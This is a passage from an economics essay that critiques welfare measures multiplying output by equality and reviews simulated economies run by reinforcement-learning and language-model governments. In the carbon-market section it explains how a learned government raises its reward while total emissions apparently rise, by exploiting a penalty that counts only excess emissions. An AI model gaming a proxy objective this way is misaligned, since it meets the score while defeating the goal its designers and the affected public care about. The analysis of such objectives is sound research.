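corrected GDP = GDP × bottom half's share ÷ (5 × top tenth's share)

Under complete equality, the bottom half receives 50 percent of income and the top tenth 10 percent, and the correction disappears, but it grows quickly with inequality. In a country where the bottom half receives 25 percent and the top tenth 30 percent, which is fairly equal by world standards, corrected GDP is only a sixth of GDP.

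This formula also lowers corrected GDP whenever the top tenth gains income and nobody else's income changes. If total income in that country is 100, corrected GDP is 16.7. It falls to 13.8 if the top tenth gains 10, and rises to 28.3 if the top tenth instead loses half its income. Income transfers among the 40 percent of people between the top tenth and the bottom half have no effect. Sen's product, which Majumder and colleagues mention as a variant, avoids all three results.

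The index subtracts a fixed amount per tonne of emissions. The calculation converts a cost of $257 in 2024 prices to $303 in 2021 prices. Prices rose from 2021 to 2024, so the converted figure should be lower, roughly $220, and the deduction seems to be more than a third too large.

They find that the emissions correction takes a larger share of GDP in poorer countries and is almost zero in the richest ones. UNDP's index shows the opposite pattern, with the heaviest penalties on rich countries. Both results can be right because the two measures scale the penalty differently. UNDP's factor depends on emissions per person. Subtracting a price for each tonne emitted reduces GDP by a percentage that depends on emissions per dollar of output, which tend to be higher in poorer countries. UNDP's factor is therefore better for comparing how much each person pollutes, while subtraction is better for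 comparing how much of a country's output remains after deducting the cost of its pollution.

Kandasamy's proposal, the Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index, is meant as a warning signal for governments. It is

(1 − G) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer prices

divided by its own value in 2010. A result below 1 means that things have got worse since then. Kandasamy applied it to the G7 countries to check whether the gains from automation, including by AI, were reaching households. In all seven the index lay below growth in GDP per person, and the gap widened after 2022.

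Most of that gap comes from inflation. Real GDP already excludes price rises, and dividing it by consumer prices removes them a second time. American consumer prices rose 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026, which alone lowers the index by 20 percent. The increase in the American Gini coefficient since 2010 lowers the index by 3 percent.

Kandasamy defends the second division by noting that GDP and household spending cover different goods, whose prices can diverge. The right correction for that divergence is the ratio between the two price indices. If both price indices rise by 20 percent, household purchasing power has kept pace with output and no correction is needed, yet Kandasamy's index falls by 17 percent.

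The index would therefore trigger warnings in healthy economies. Kandasamy suggests 0.85 as an illustrative alarm level. In a country with constant inequality, real growth of 1.5 percent per person and inflation of 2 percent, the index would fall by about 0.5 percent a year and cross that level after 33 years of rising living standards. Even in Kandasamy's scenario of well-governed automation, with growth of 1.8 percent and inflation of 2.5 percent, the index declines once inequality has stabilised. Without the division by consumer prices, the index would be Sen's measure relative to 2010, which is reasonable to monitor.

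### How bounds and penalties decide the ranking

The HDI multiplies its components, so raising the upper bound for life expectancy from 85 to 100 years would scale every country's life expectancy component by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Moving the lower bound, at which the component reaches zero, can change the ranking, and the correct lower bound cannot be determined from the data. With the 2015 figures, Georgia has a slightly higher HDI than Sri Lanka, because its better schooling outweighs a life expectancy two years shorter. If the lower bound were 40 years instead of 20, those two years would count for more and Sri Lanka would be narrowly ahead.

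The pollution term is zero at its upper bound, which is why UNDP's choice of maxima has such a large effect. The table applies four of the formulas to Hickel's 2015 data.

| | Sweden | Costa Rica | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI | 0.929 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| UNDP's adjusted index, official maxima | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| UNDP's adjusted index, Hickel's lower maxima | 0.512 | 0.694 | 0.725 |
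| Sustainable Development Index | 0.33 | 0.830 | 0.825 |

Sweden leads in the first two rows, Sri Lanka in the third and Costa Rica in the last, even though the people, their incomes and their emissions are the same in every row.

The exponential penalty in the three-factor product never reaches zero, so it needs no maximum, but the choice of c affects the ranking just as the choice of a maximum does. If we multiply each country's HDI by exp(−c × carbon), with carbon in tonnes per person, Sweden ranks first of the three when c is below about 0.024, and Sri Lanka ranks first when c is above that. Sweden would therefore rank first at 0.02, the value used in the five-person example, but last at 0.03.

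## What simulated governments did when told to maximise the product

Besides ranking real countries, researchers have built simulated economies in which a government searches for the policy that maximises output times equality or a similar measure.

The workers or firms in these simulations are computer programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Each program tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and gradually takes the better-rewarded actions more often. A worker's reward is its utility, which rises with its coins and falls with its effort. The government is another such program, which chooses taxes or pollution allowances and whose reward is the rise in a welfare function. Workers have no preset response to a tax, so they learn to work less if doing so raises their utility.

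### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tax simulation from which the carbon-market study was later developed. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Without being told to specialise, the most skilled agents learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather materials and sell them.

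Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the government sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the agents. In one version the government tries to maximise output times the normalised equality index, and in another a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with more weight on poorer agents.

Training the agents and the government at once is difficult because agents that face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working and never discover that work can pay. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the utility that agents lose by working, then random taxes, and began training the government only after the agents had adapted.

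The researchers compared the learned taxes with three alternatives: no taxes, a version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly incomes respond to taxes.

| Government's goal | Lead over Saez, 4 agents | Lead over Saez, 10 agents | Better of Saez and US taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output × equality | more than 12% | more than 8.6% | often US |
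| Weighted sum of utilities | more than 8% | more than 2% | always Saez |

For anyone choosing between existing tax systems, the last column matters more than the size of the leads. The Saez taxes always beat the US ones on the weighted sum but often lost to them on the product, especially with ten agents. The simulated world was the same in both cases, so which system a government judged better would depend largely on the welfare function it picked.

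The 12 percent lead is also less impressive than it sounds, because Saez derived his formula for a weighted sum of utilities, not for the product. Zheng and colleagues gave the formula some help by trying many values for the responsiveness of incomes and using whichever scored best, in one case about 3, instead of an ordinary statistical estimate of about 0.87. The leads on the weighted sum are the fairer test of the learned taxes, and they are smaller. In a simple economy where everyone decides only once and nobody trades, the case Saez's formula was made for, the learned taxes matched it.

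With four agents, both goals led to similar taxes. The highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates on the brackets just below and above. The most skilled agent passed on 46 percent more to the others than under the alternatives. High-income agents learned to bunch their earnings in certain years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. Zheng and colleagues write that their economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the learned rates. With ten agents, the two goals led to different taxes, and rates were lower overall when the goal was the product.

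The formula itself explains one of the government's incentives. Under the normalised index, the richest agent's coins have no weight, so the score doesn't change if that agent earns another 100 coins and keeps them all. If the agent pays 50 of them in tax and the government shares the tax equally among everyone, the score rises by exactly 50. The government therefore gains from the richest agent's work only through the tax that agent pays and the materials it buys from others.

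When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up in the simulation, the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were far below that bracket. So even a government that ignores the richest agent's welfare can have a good reason not to tax that agent too heavily.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function, and the agents can respond to taxes only in ways the simulation allows. They can shift income between years, for example, but can't hide it. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

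### A carbon market with five firms

Wang and colleagues turned this world into a carbon market with five firms and gave the government the three-factor product as its reward. A firm uses up allowances when it produces, and earns coins in proportion to its size. It can also spend coins on research that lowers its emissions, trade allowances with other firms, or complete a government-certified green project.

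A firm spends coins and effort to complete a green project and receives one allowance. The project also adds clean energy that all five firms use. If five firms of size 1 have done no research, five completed projects halve the emissions from everything the firms produce.

At the start of each of ten years, the government decides how many of its remaining allowances to issue. It sets aside a tenth of that year's allowances for a new green project and chooses how to divide the rest among the firms. The government could also set the fine for excess emissions, but Wang and colleagues kept it constant in most experiments. They explain that a very high fine makes firms avoid any excess, which reduces production and trade, while a very low one leads to unchecked production, low equality and extremely high emissions.

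The rival allocation rules came from practice. Grandfathering divides the year's allowances according to past emissions, benchmarking uses emissions intensity, and the third rule uses firm size. Wang and colleagues combined these rules with three schedules for the ten years: the same total every year, a total that falls steadily, and a curve based on data and forecasts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In their detailed comparison, they tested the learned policy against each schedule combined with allocation by firm size.

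| Policy | What the firms did | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Same total every year | Much production and much research | High, with some firms far above their allowances |
| Steadily falling total | Little economic activity, higher equality | Less excess |
| Curved schedule | Less production, more research | Lower, with less excess |
| Learned policy | More production, less research, many more green projects | Higher, with less excess |

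Wang and colleagues report higher social welfare under the learned policy, and suggest that its more varied treatment of the firms may be the reason. They give these results in words and charts, but don't say how much total emissions rose or which of the rival rules they are comparing them with. In their introduction, they refer to "significant carbon emission reductions", which describes the curved schedule better than the policy their government learned.

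The comparison also favoured the learned policy in two ways. The government could see each firm's size, research ability and emissions and adjust its allocation every year, while each rival rule divided the allowances by a single indicator. And the researchers scored all the policies with the function that only the learned one had been trained to maximise. Its higher score shows that the training worked, but not that the policy is better by any other standard, and it may well be worse on total emissions.

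### How emissions can rise while excess emissions fall

The formula allows this combination because total emissions are the sum of excess emissions and the allowances that firms use. If a government moves unused allowances to firms that would otherwise exceed their limit, excess emissions fall while total emissions can rise.

Suppose there are two firms and 100 allowances. The larger firm wants to emit 75 units but emits less when it has to pay fines, and the smaller one needs only 20. The table uses the same c = 0.02 as the five-person example.

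| | Equal split | Split by need |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances, larger and smaller firm | 50 and 50 | 75 and 25 |
| Emissions, larger and smaller firm | 60 and 20 | 75 and 20 |
| Unused allowances | 30 | 5 |
| Excess emissions | 10 | 0 |
| Total emissions | 80 | 95 |
| Penalty factor, counting only the excess | 0.82 | 1 |
| Penalty factor, counting all emissions | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Splitting the allowances by need raises the score by 22 percent even before counting the larger firm's additional output, although the firms emit 19 percent more. If the penalty covered all emissions, the same change would lower the score by 26 percent unless gains in output and equality offset the loss. Because the penalty covers only emissions above the allowances, the implied carbon price of c × Y applies only to those emissions. Below that level the price is zero, so a government that maximises the product has no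 reason to leave an allowance unused if a firm could earn something with it.

Trade could have removed the excess in this example without increasing emissions, since the smaller firm has 30 allowances to spare and the larger one needs 10. In the simulated market, though, a firm can post only a limited number of offers, a trade happens only if another firm accepts the price, and firms' allowances reset after each period. Some mismatch is likely to remain, so the government can gain by allocating allowances more precisely.

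The green projects may also have contributed to the increase. They lower the emissions from each unit of production, so firms can produce more with the same number of allowances. If production grows faster than emissions per unit fall, total emissions rise. The reported results fit this explanation, but also others. Retraining the same government with total emissions in the exponent would show how much of the increase comes from the choice of penalty.

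The learned policy probably didn't reduce excess emissions simply by issuing more allowances. The government had a limited stock of them for the whole ten years. It could choose when to issue them and to which firms, but it couldn't change the limit, which was the real climate policy in the simulation.

### What the richest firm's zero weight rewards

As in the five-person economy, a coin counts double under the normalised index if the poorest firm earns it and not at all if the richest does. The government in the carbon market has no income tax to redistribute the richest firm's earnings, so they can raise the score only if the firm spends them on something that helps the others, such as a green project or allowances from another firm.

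Selling allowances to the richest firm is especially good for the score. If that firm pays the poorest firm 10 coins for allowances, the rank-weighted sum rises by 20, because the buyer's loss has a weight of zero and the seller's gain has a weight of two. The formula therefore rewards a government for giving poor firms more allowances than they need and the richest firm fewer than it needs, as long as the richest firm buys the rest instead of exceeding its limit.

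A subsidy of this kind transfers income from large companies to small ones, and a government that uses the product may introduce it through what looks like a technical decision about allowances. The subsidy might still be good policy, and many people would like large companies to pay small ones for the right to pollute.

It is unclear whether the learned policy did this, because Wang and colleagues don't report how it divided allowances between the richest firm and the others. They did find that the flow of coins from trading closely followed the equality of each policy, as one would expect if trade moved money from richer to poorer firms.

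Fines also give the government an odd incentive to prefer that the richest firm, rather than the poorest, exceeds its allowances by a given amount. The excess emissions lower the score in either case, but the coins the richest firm loses as a fine don't, whereas each coin the poorest firm loses lowers the rank-weighted sum by 2. The plain Gini index would have given the richest firm's coins a small weight, which would have weakened these incentives without removing them.

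Wang and colleagues based the simulation's settings on basic economic principles instead of data about a particular market. In the conference version of the study, they describe adjusting the settings so that investments in cleaner production were risky and slow to pay off, as they are in reality, and so that firms would escape the fines only after investing enough. They list the lack of an empirical model of these investments as a weakness. In their ethical statement, they write that they "do not endorse the use of learned policies for actual policy making".

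### Simulated governments since 2025

Some later researchers have kept the product of output and equality as the goal and improved how the government learns. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the four-agent tax world. Their government first learns to infer the agents' hidden skills from their behaviour, then tests taxes on a model of how such agents would respond. It reached about the same output as a government trained by a standard method, with more equality. A third government, which also used a predictive model but didn't try to infer skills, raised equality but reduced output so much that its score was lower. The product worked as intended here, since it penalised a policy that pursued one goal and neglected the other.

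In *TaxAgent* (2025), Wang, Fang and colleagues, a different group from the carbon-market researchers, replaced the trained government with a large language model. Language models also played the 50 households, which decided each month how much to work and spend. The government received figures for past output and equality, and instructions to build the society it considered best. The instructions didn't mention the product.

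The researchers then scored the results by multiplying average wealth by an index of wealth equality. The language model's taxes did no better than the US or Saez taxes for the first 40 months of the ten-year simulation, but scored highest over the last 40. This suggests the model's own idea of a good society led to policies that also score well on the product, though the two figures in its instructions may have hinted at what the researchers wanted. The result doesn't show what a language model would do if it set out to maximise the product.

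The economy without taxes had the lowest output in this simulation but always had the highest in the AI Economist, so whether equality and output conflict at all can depend on how researchers build the economy. In the AI Economist, taxes mainly discourage work, while in the newer simulation wages and prices also fall when households buy too little.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, studied governments that compete for capital by setting taxes. They changed the goal to

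W = log(Y) × (1 − G)

where G combines inequality of income and of wealth. They took the logarithm of output to keep the numbers small and the training stable. But this isn't the same as taking the logarithm of the whole product, which would leave every ranking unchanged. At the outputs they report, around 5 million, a 1 percent fall in the equality index now takes about 17 percent more output to offset, compared with 1 percent under the product.

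This is close to raising the equality index to the 15th power. In a large population with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, income gains for anyone in roughly the top third would lower the score. The weight on equality also depends on the unit of output, and would fall by almost half if the governments counted output in thousands.

With two governments, Guo and colleagues' learning method led to 4.1 percent higher output than a standard method in which each program learns independently. The Gini coefficients for income and wealth were about 5 percent lower, but household consumption was 4.8 percent lower too. With five governments, their method led to the least inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods they tested, but the lowest output.

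Under the product, Guo and colleagues' method would also have beaten the method with the highest output, but by a much smaller margin. The highest-output method had an income Gini coefficient of 0.37, against 0.29 for theirs. On the income figures alone, their economy scores 3 percent higher under the product and 11 percent higher under the logarithmic version. Its output could have been 80 percent below the rival's without its logarithmic score falling behind, whereas under the product a shortfall of a little over 10 percent would have put the rival ahead. The logarithmic change, which the researchers made for numerical convenience, thus gave their governments a far more egalitarian goal than the product would have.

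*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the product with a sum of workers' utilities, as in traditional tax theory, and divided each worker's utility by their pre-tax income. Unlike the product, this sum accounts for the effort of working. A language model set the taxes for up to 100 workers, also played by a language model, whose incomes and occupations followed US census data.

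With the actual US tax brackets, the learned taxes scored 93 percent higher than current US rates, and rates based on Saez's approach scored 114 percent higher. The Saez rates beat the learned taxes in both of the study's main comparisons, although the abstract presents the learned taxes as an improvement on Saez. The Saez rates had an advantage, because the researchers found them by adjusting the taxes that the language model had already learned.

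Dividing by income can also make the score fall when everyone gets richer. Suppose that utility is the square root of income, ignoring taxes and effort. A worker with an income of 100 adds 10/100, or 0.1, to the score, but with an income of 400 the same worker adds 20/400, or 0.05. The score would halve if everyone became four times as rich, which is a worse failure of monotonicity than any that the product has. Zheng and colleagues used similar weights in their weighted sum, but scaled them to add up to 1, which avoids this problem.

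Rawat describes a recent climate simulation, RICE-N, in which each region maximises the utility of its own consumption rather than a score for the whole world. Regions that negotiated over emissions cuts slowed warming but lost a little output. They also shared the cost of the cuts more equally than regions that didn't negotiate.

Another simulation, JUSTICE (2025), rewards regions for higher world output and lower global temperature, and reports equality separately. The researchers trained it with 100 different weightings of the two goals and kept every policy that no other policy beat on both. Unlike in the carbon market, a policy in JUSTICE can't score better on climate by fitting more emissions within the allowances, because global temperature depends on everything the regions emit.

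## Whether the product tracks how well people's lives go

Workers in the AI Economist lose utility when they work, but a government that maximises output times equality counts only the coins they end up with. Its score can therefore rise while every worker becomes worse off. The same can happen with any measure built from incomes and national totals.

### More work, more income, lower well-being

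Suppose each person's well-being is income minus the burden of earning it, and the burden grows with the square of the hours worked. Working 10 percent more hours then increases the burden by 21 percent. If the five people choose their hours freely, each works until the burden equals half their income.

Now the government adds 10 percent to every wage. It pays for this with a fixed charge on each person, set in advance to equal the subsidy that person will receive. Nobody can lower the charge by working less, so everyone works 10 percent more.

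| Income before | Burden of work | Well-being | Income after | Burden of work | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 6.05 | 4.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 33 | 18.15 | 14.85 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 24.2 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 110 | 60.5 | 49.5 |

All five would vote to abolish the subsidy. But output has grown from 200 to 220 with equality unchanged, so the three-factor product rises from 81.9 to 90.1. Even if the extra production adds two units of excess emissions, the product still rises to 86.5.

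In this example, a larger subsidy reduces well-being further even as it raises the product. A 50 percent subsidy raises output by half and lowers everyone's well-being by a quarter. A 100 percent subsidy doubles output and leaves people no better off than if they had never worked. A government that maximised the product would have no reason to stop there unless emissions grew too fast.

The product counts the income people lose by working less but not the time they gain. This omission affects ordinary decisions about retirement ages, parental leave or the length of the working week, so it matters even though real governments seldom consider policies that harm everyone.

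### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Measures that aren't based on income can have this problem too. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, considered any rule that assigns a number to each complete description of the world. They proved that if the number depends on anything besides people's utilities, there are two states such that everyone strictly prefers one but the rule ranks the other higher. The theorem assumes that everybody wants more of some good, and that the rule is continuous in that good, so a tiny increase in it changes the score only slightly.

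The proof starts by assuming that the rule gives weight to something besides utility. There must then be states A and B such that each person has the same utility in both but A scores higher. If everyone in B gets a little more of a good that they all want, they are all better off than in A. But by continuity, B still scores lower than A if the increase is small enough.

In the five-person example, someone who works 10 percent too little loses exactly as much well-being as someone who works 10 percent too much. Each person is therefore as well off in a leisurely society with incomes of 9, 18, 27, 36 and 90 as in a hard-working one with incomes of 11, 22, 33, 44 and 110. Output times the normalised index is 90 in the leisurely society and 110 in the hard-working one. If each person in the leisurely society gets another 0.1, all five prefer it to the hard-working one, but its score rises only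 to 90.5.

The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common or realistic. It also doesn't count against multiplying output by equality if people care only about their own income, because the score then depends only on how well off they are. Kaplow and Shavell aimed the theorem mainly at principles of fairness, such as the view that the punishment should fit the crime. They also named the view that social decisions should focus on people's capabilities instead of their utilities, which Rodriguez used to defend the Human Development Index.

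Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) replied in a comment with the same title. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) report in their answer that Fleurbaey et al. accept the theorem for a single society whose members have given preferences, but object that social choice theorists usually mean more by "welfarism". Those theorists also require every society to use the same ranking of utilities, whatever its members' preferences, and the Pareto principle supports that only with further assumptions, such as independence.

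This leaves some room for fairness. A country where most fortunes are inherited could give the worse off more weight than a country where people earned their fortunes. Neither would have to override a unanimous preference, as long as it applied its weights to well-being. Kaplow and Shavell agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose, since the principles they criticise use information other than well-being within a single society. The product does that too, because it counts income regardless of what people gave up to earn it. The comment therefore doesn't defend the product against their criticism, though it does help someone who wants to apply a chosen degree of inequality aversion to well-being.

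*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) describes a way to combine fairness with the Pareto principle, in which everyone has a right to the fairest available outcome but people can waive that right together. An option ranks above the fairest outcome if everyone prefers it, and otherwise fairness prevails.

Chang's rule isn't continuous. Kaplow and Shavell objected that it could let the smallest saving in administrative costs outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone agrees to it. The rule also violates independence, since the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Kaplow and Shavell called this absurd. Chang considers it a natural result of rights that people can bargain away, because what someone will accept in exchange for a right depends on what they could otherwise insist on.

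A planner could borrow the idea by maximising the product only among policies that have no alternative everyone prefers. That would exclude the wage subsidy, but a small transfer could make it eligible again. Suppose the government combines the subsidy with a transfer of 0.1 from the richest person to the poorest, whose well-being rises to 5.05. If the only alternative is no change, not everyone prefers that alternative any more. The planner would then adopt the subsidy with the transfer, although four of the five people are worse off.

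### Who breathes the smoke

Suppose two towns have the same five incomes and the same 10 units of excess emissions. The smoke drifts over the homes of the two poorest people in one town and the two richest in the other. Breathing it is as bad for each of them as losing 4 units of income.

| | Smoke over the two poorest | Smoke over the two richest |
|---|---|---|
| Three-factor product | 81.9 | 81.9 |
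| Incomes minus harm | 6, 16, 30, 40, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 36, 96 |
| Simple total | 192 | 192 |
| Total with normalised rank weights | 86 | 98 |

The last row uses the product's own rank weights but subtracts each person's harm before applying them. Without any harm the total would be 100, so the smoke lowers it by 14 percent in one town and 2 percent in the other. The product applies the same 18 percent penalty to both.

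Rich people may be willing to pay more to be rid of the smoke. If everyone affected would pay 10 percent of their income, the harm is worth 14 units in the rich neighbourhood and 3 in the poor one. With the rank weights, the smoke still lowers the total more when it falls on the poor (by 5) than when it falls on the rich (by 2).

Taking more care over the national totals would not help. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, studied measures that first add up each kind of deprivation across people and then combine the totals. They proved that no such measure can meet three conditions:

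- If two people exchange their entire circumstances, the result stays the same.
- In at least some cases, the result changes if two people exchange only one kind of deprivation.
- If the total for one kind of deprivation rises and no other total falls, overall deprivation rises.

If each total treats people alike, moving smoke from a rich person to an equally vulnerable poor one doesn't change any score calculated from the totals, because the list of incomes and the list of exposures stay the same.

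Two burdens aren't always clearly worse when the same person bears both. Pattanaik and colleagues think the case for treating them as worse is compelling when having more of one good makes losing another less harmful. For example, illness does more damage to someone who is badly nourished. Money and clean air often fit this pattern, because smoke does less harm to people who can afford to avoid it. But if clean air mattered more to richer people, perhaps because they have gardens to enjoy it in, moving the smoke to them would help the worse off but cause a larger loss, so our intuitions about the move would conflict.

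Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, regard it as sound to measure each person's overall deprivation first and then combine the results across people. They found that national totals are guaranteed to give the same result only under "extremely stringent conditions". One simple case is a planner who adds up incomes and subtracts harm without caring about distribution, as in the row of simple totals. This case doesn't cover people who multiply by an equality index, because they do care about distribution.

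The best defence of the product is that it was written for a carbon market. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a firm emits it, so the harm doesn't fall on any particular neighbourhood. This answers part of the objection, but coal power stations also produce smoke that harms people near them, and the same warming does more harm to people who can't afford to protect themselves.

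Using totals also has a practical defence, because many countries collect income and pollution data in separate surveys that researchers can't match person by person. Pattanaik and colleagues accept that this can force researchers to use totals, and see no remedy except collecting the data together. This defence doesn't apply to simulations, because the program can record each agent's coins and the pollution around it at every step.

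### One price for people who want different things

Suppose Anna and Ben each earn 30 and breathe the same smoke. Anna has asthma and would give up 9 units of income for clean air, while Ben would give up only 1. A planner who values clean air at 5 units for each of them gets the total right but undervalues it for Anna and overvalues it for Ben. If a clean-up costs each of them 4, the planner will count it as a gain for Ben even though it leaves him worse off.

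Eden and Mota Freitas (2023), in *Income Anonymity*, show that differences in tastes limit how a planner can rank outcomes, even if the planner looks only at incomes. They combine the Pareto principle with a requirement that, when everyone faces the same prices, the ranking does not depend on who receives which income. The product of output and equality meets the second requirement, but when tastes differ, at most one ranking meets both.

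Suppose Anna and Ben each have an income of 100, and Anna always spends half of hers on heating while Ben always spends a quarter of his. If the price of heating falls to a sixteenth of its old level, Anna could live as well as before on 25, and Ben on 50.

1. By the Pareto principle, 25 for Anna and 50 for Ben at the new price is exactly as good as 100 each at the old one.
2. Since it doesn't matter who has which income, 50 for Anna and 25 for Ben is equally good.
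3. At the old price, Anna would need 200 to live as well as she does on 50 now, and Ben would need 50 to live as well as he does on 25.

At the old price, incomes of 200 and 50 must therefore be exactly as good as 100 each. Multiplying the two incomes gives 10,000 in both cases, and the only ranking that works for tastes like these adds up the logarithms of incomes, which is Atkinson's measure with ε = 1. Output times the plain equality index gives 175 for the unequal pair and 200 for the equal one, and the normalised version gives 100 and 200. Both versions therefore conflict with the Pareto principle in some cases, as Hammond's proof about rank weights also implies.

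For some combinations of tastes, no ranking satisfies both conditions. Eden and Mota Freitas also accept that equal treatment of incomes isn't always fair. Amartya Sen's example is a disabled person who must spend money to get around, and so has much less left to live on than a non-disabled person with the same income.

### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey has long argued for a measure that begins with each person's own preferences. A planner chooses a reference level for something other than income, such as clean air, and asks what income at that level would be just as good for the person as their actual situation. This equivalent income, y*, solves

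uᵢ(yᵢ*, q₀) = uᵢ(yᵢ, qᵢ)

where yᵢ is the person's income, qᵢ the quality of the air they breathe, q₀ the reference quality and uᵢ a utility function that represents their preferences. With clean air as the reference, equivalent income is actual income minus what the person would pay for clean air. It is 21 for Anna and 29 for Ben.

If Anna and Ben each pay 4 for a clean-up, both end up with 26. The total rises from 50 to 52 and is divided more equally, but Ben loses 3. If Anna instead pays 7 and Ben pays 1, they end up with 23 and 29, so Anna still gains and Ben loses nothing.

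Planners can keep the Gini coefficient by multiplying total equivalent income by the plain equality index of equivalent incomes. This score respects the Pareto principle because it rises whenever someone becomes better off by their own judgment and nobody becomes worse off. In the wage subsidy example, the well-being columns are equivalent incomes with no work as the reference, and the score falls by 1 percent. Each person's equivalent income already includes the harm pollution does to them, so an emissions penalty would need to cover only harm to people not counted in the total, such as future generations.

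The choice of reference level matters. If a planner uses today's smoke instead of clean air, Anna and Ben both have an equivalent income of 30, and Anna's asthma gives her no special claim to help. *Equivalent income* (Fleurbaey 2016) treats the choice as an ethical one. A critic may find this arbitrary, but Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert point out that using plain income is a value judgment too. It amounts to deciding that Anna and Ben are equally well off.

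Equivalent income also requires more data, because statisticians need to know each person's income, exposure to pollution, and how much that person would pay for cleaner air. They can ask people this amount in surveys or infer it from how satisfied people in different circumstances are with their lives, but both methods leave wide margins of error. Blanchet and Fleurbaey think the measure fits well with national accounts. They are much less hopeful about adding sustainability, which would need projections far beyond what statistical offices now produce.

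In *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, Baqaee and Burstein ask how much of an economy's labour, capital and other resources would be left over after the winners from a change had fully compensated the losers. Answering this requires data on spending and on how people respond to prices, but no welfare weights to weigh one person's gains against another's.

The result depends on how the government can compensate people who lose out. In one example, China grows from 5 to 20 percent of the world economy. If American workers cannot change industries, the United States gains 0.8 percent when the government can compensate the losers with costless transfers. It loses about 16 percent when the government can use only tariffs and has to spread the revenue without targeting the losers. The measure gives no extra weight to surplus that goes to the poor unless people in the economy themselves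 care about inequality, so it can replace output in the product but not the equality index.

### Jones and Klenow's measure

In 2016 the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a measure that includes leisure and length of life and needs less information about individual tastes. It compares the United States with another country from the viewpoint of someone who will live as a random person in either, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. The measure, λ, is the factor by which you would have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make life there exactly as attractive to this person as life in the other country.

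In the simplest version, a year of life in country i is worth

uᵢ = b + ln cᵢ + v(ℓᵢ) − σᵢ²/2

where c is average consumption, v(ℓ) the value of leisure, σ² the variance of the logarithm of consumption, and b a constant that sets how valuable it is to be alive. With life expectancy e, the measure is

ln λ = (uᵢ − u_US) + uᵢ × (eᵢ − e_US)/e_US

Suppose a country has 20 percent less consumption than the United States and the same leisure, but is more equal, with σ at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Its people live 80 years instead of 78, and u is 5. Lower consumption subtracts 0.22 from ln λ, greater equality adds 0.12 and longer life adds 0.13. λ is then about 1.03, so the country is slightly better to live in than the United States. In Jones and Klenow's results, France had about two thirds of American income per person but about nine tenths of American welfare.

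The measure needs household surveys of consumption, data on hours of work, and tables of death rates, all of which many countries have. It treats inequality the same way as Atkinson's measure with ε = 1 when the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed. Because it includes leisure, it can capture the harm from the wage subsidy, which income measures miss. But it assumes everyone has the same tastes, so it doesn't solve the problem of Anna and Ben, and it counts pollution only if people die earlier or consume less as a result. Like the HDI, the simple version can't show whether the people who die young are the poor.

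### Climate models that compare ethical rules

The climate model JUSTICE can search for policies under four ethical rules, so a planner who is unsure which rule to use can see how much the choice matters. For each year, a rule combines the average consumption per person in each of 57 regions into one figure. The model then applies diminishing utility to that figure and combines the results across years.

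| Rule | Figure for each year | Policy it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Average consumption | Similar rates of emissions cuts in rich and poor countries |
| Prioritarian | Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, D | Fast early cuts, mostly by rich countries |
| Sufficientarian | Average consumption above a poverty line of $1.25 a day | Slow early cuts and the most warming |
| Egalitarian | D × (1 − G)^(1/(1 − ε)) | Fast early cuts, shared more evenly |

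The last formula rearranges the model's egalitarian rule, with concern for inequality set to full strength. It resembles output times equality, with G measuring inequality between regions, but the exponent on the equality index depends on ε. At ε = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so a higher Gini coefficient raises the last factor, whereas an egalitarian would want it to lower that factor.

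The prioritarian and egalitarian policies both keep warming below 2°C. That may not be due only to how they treat inequality, because the modellers discounted later welfare only in the utilitarian and sufficientarian rules, as is common. A utilitarian who counted later people equally would also want faster emissions cuts. The modellers also found that the egalitarian rule makes people more equal by bringing everyone down to a lower level.

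Surveys don't settle which value of ε to use. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, describe a study of 3,000 Finnish adults. Fewer than 30 percent favoured a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth that would lose half the money, which suggests a typical ε below 0.5. When the same people chose between whole income distributions, the median answer implied a value of 3 or more.

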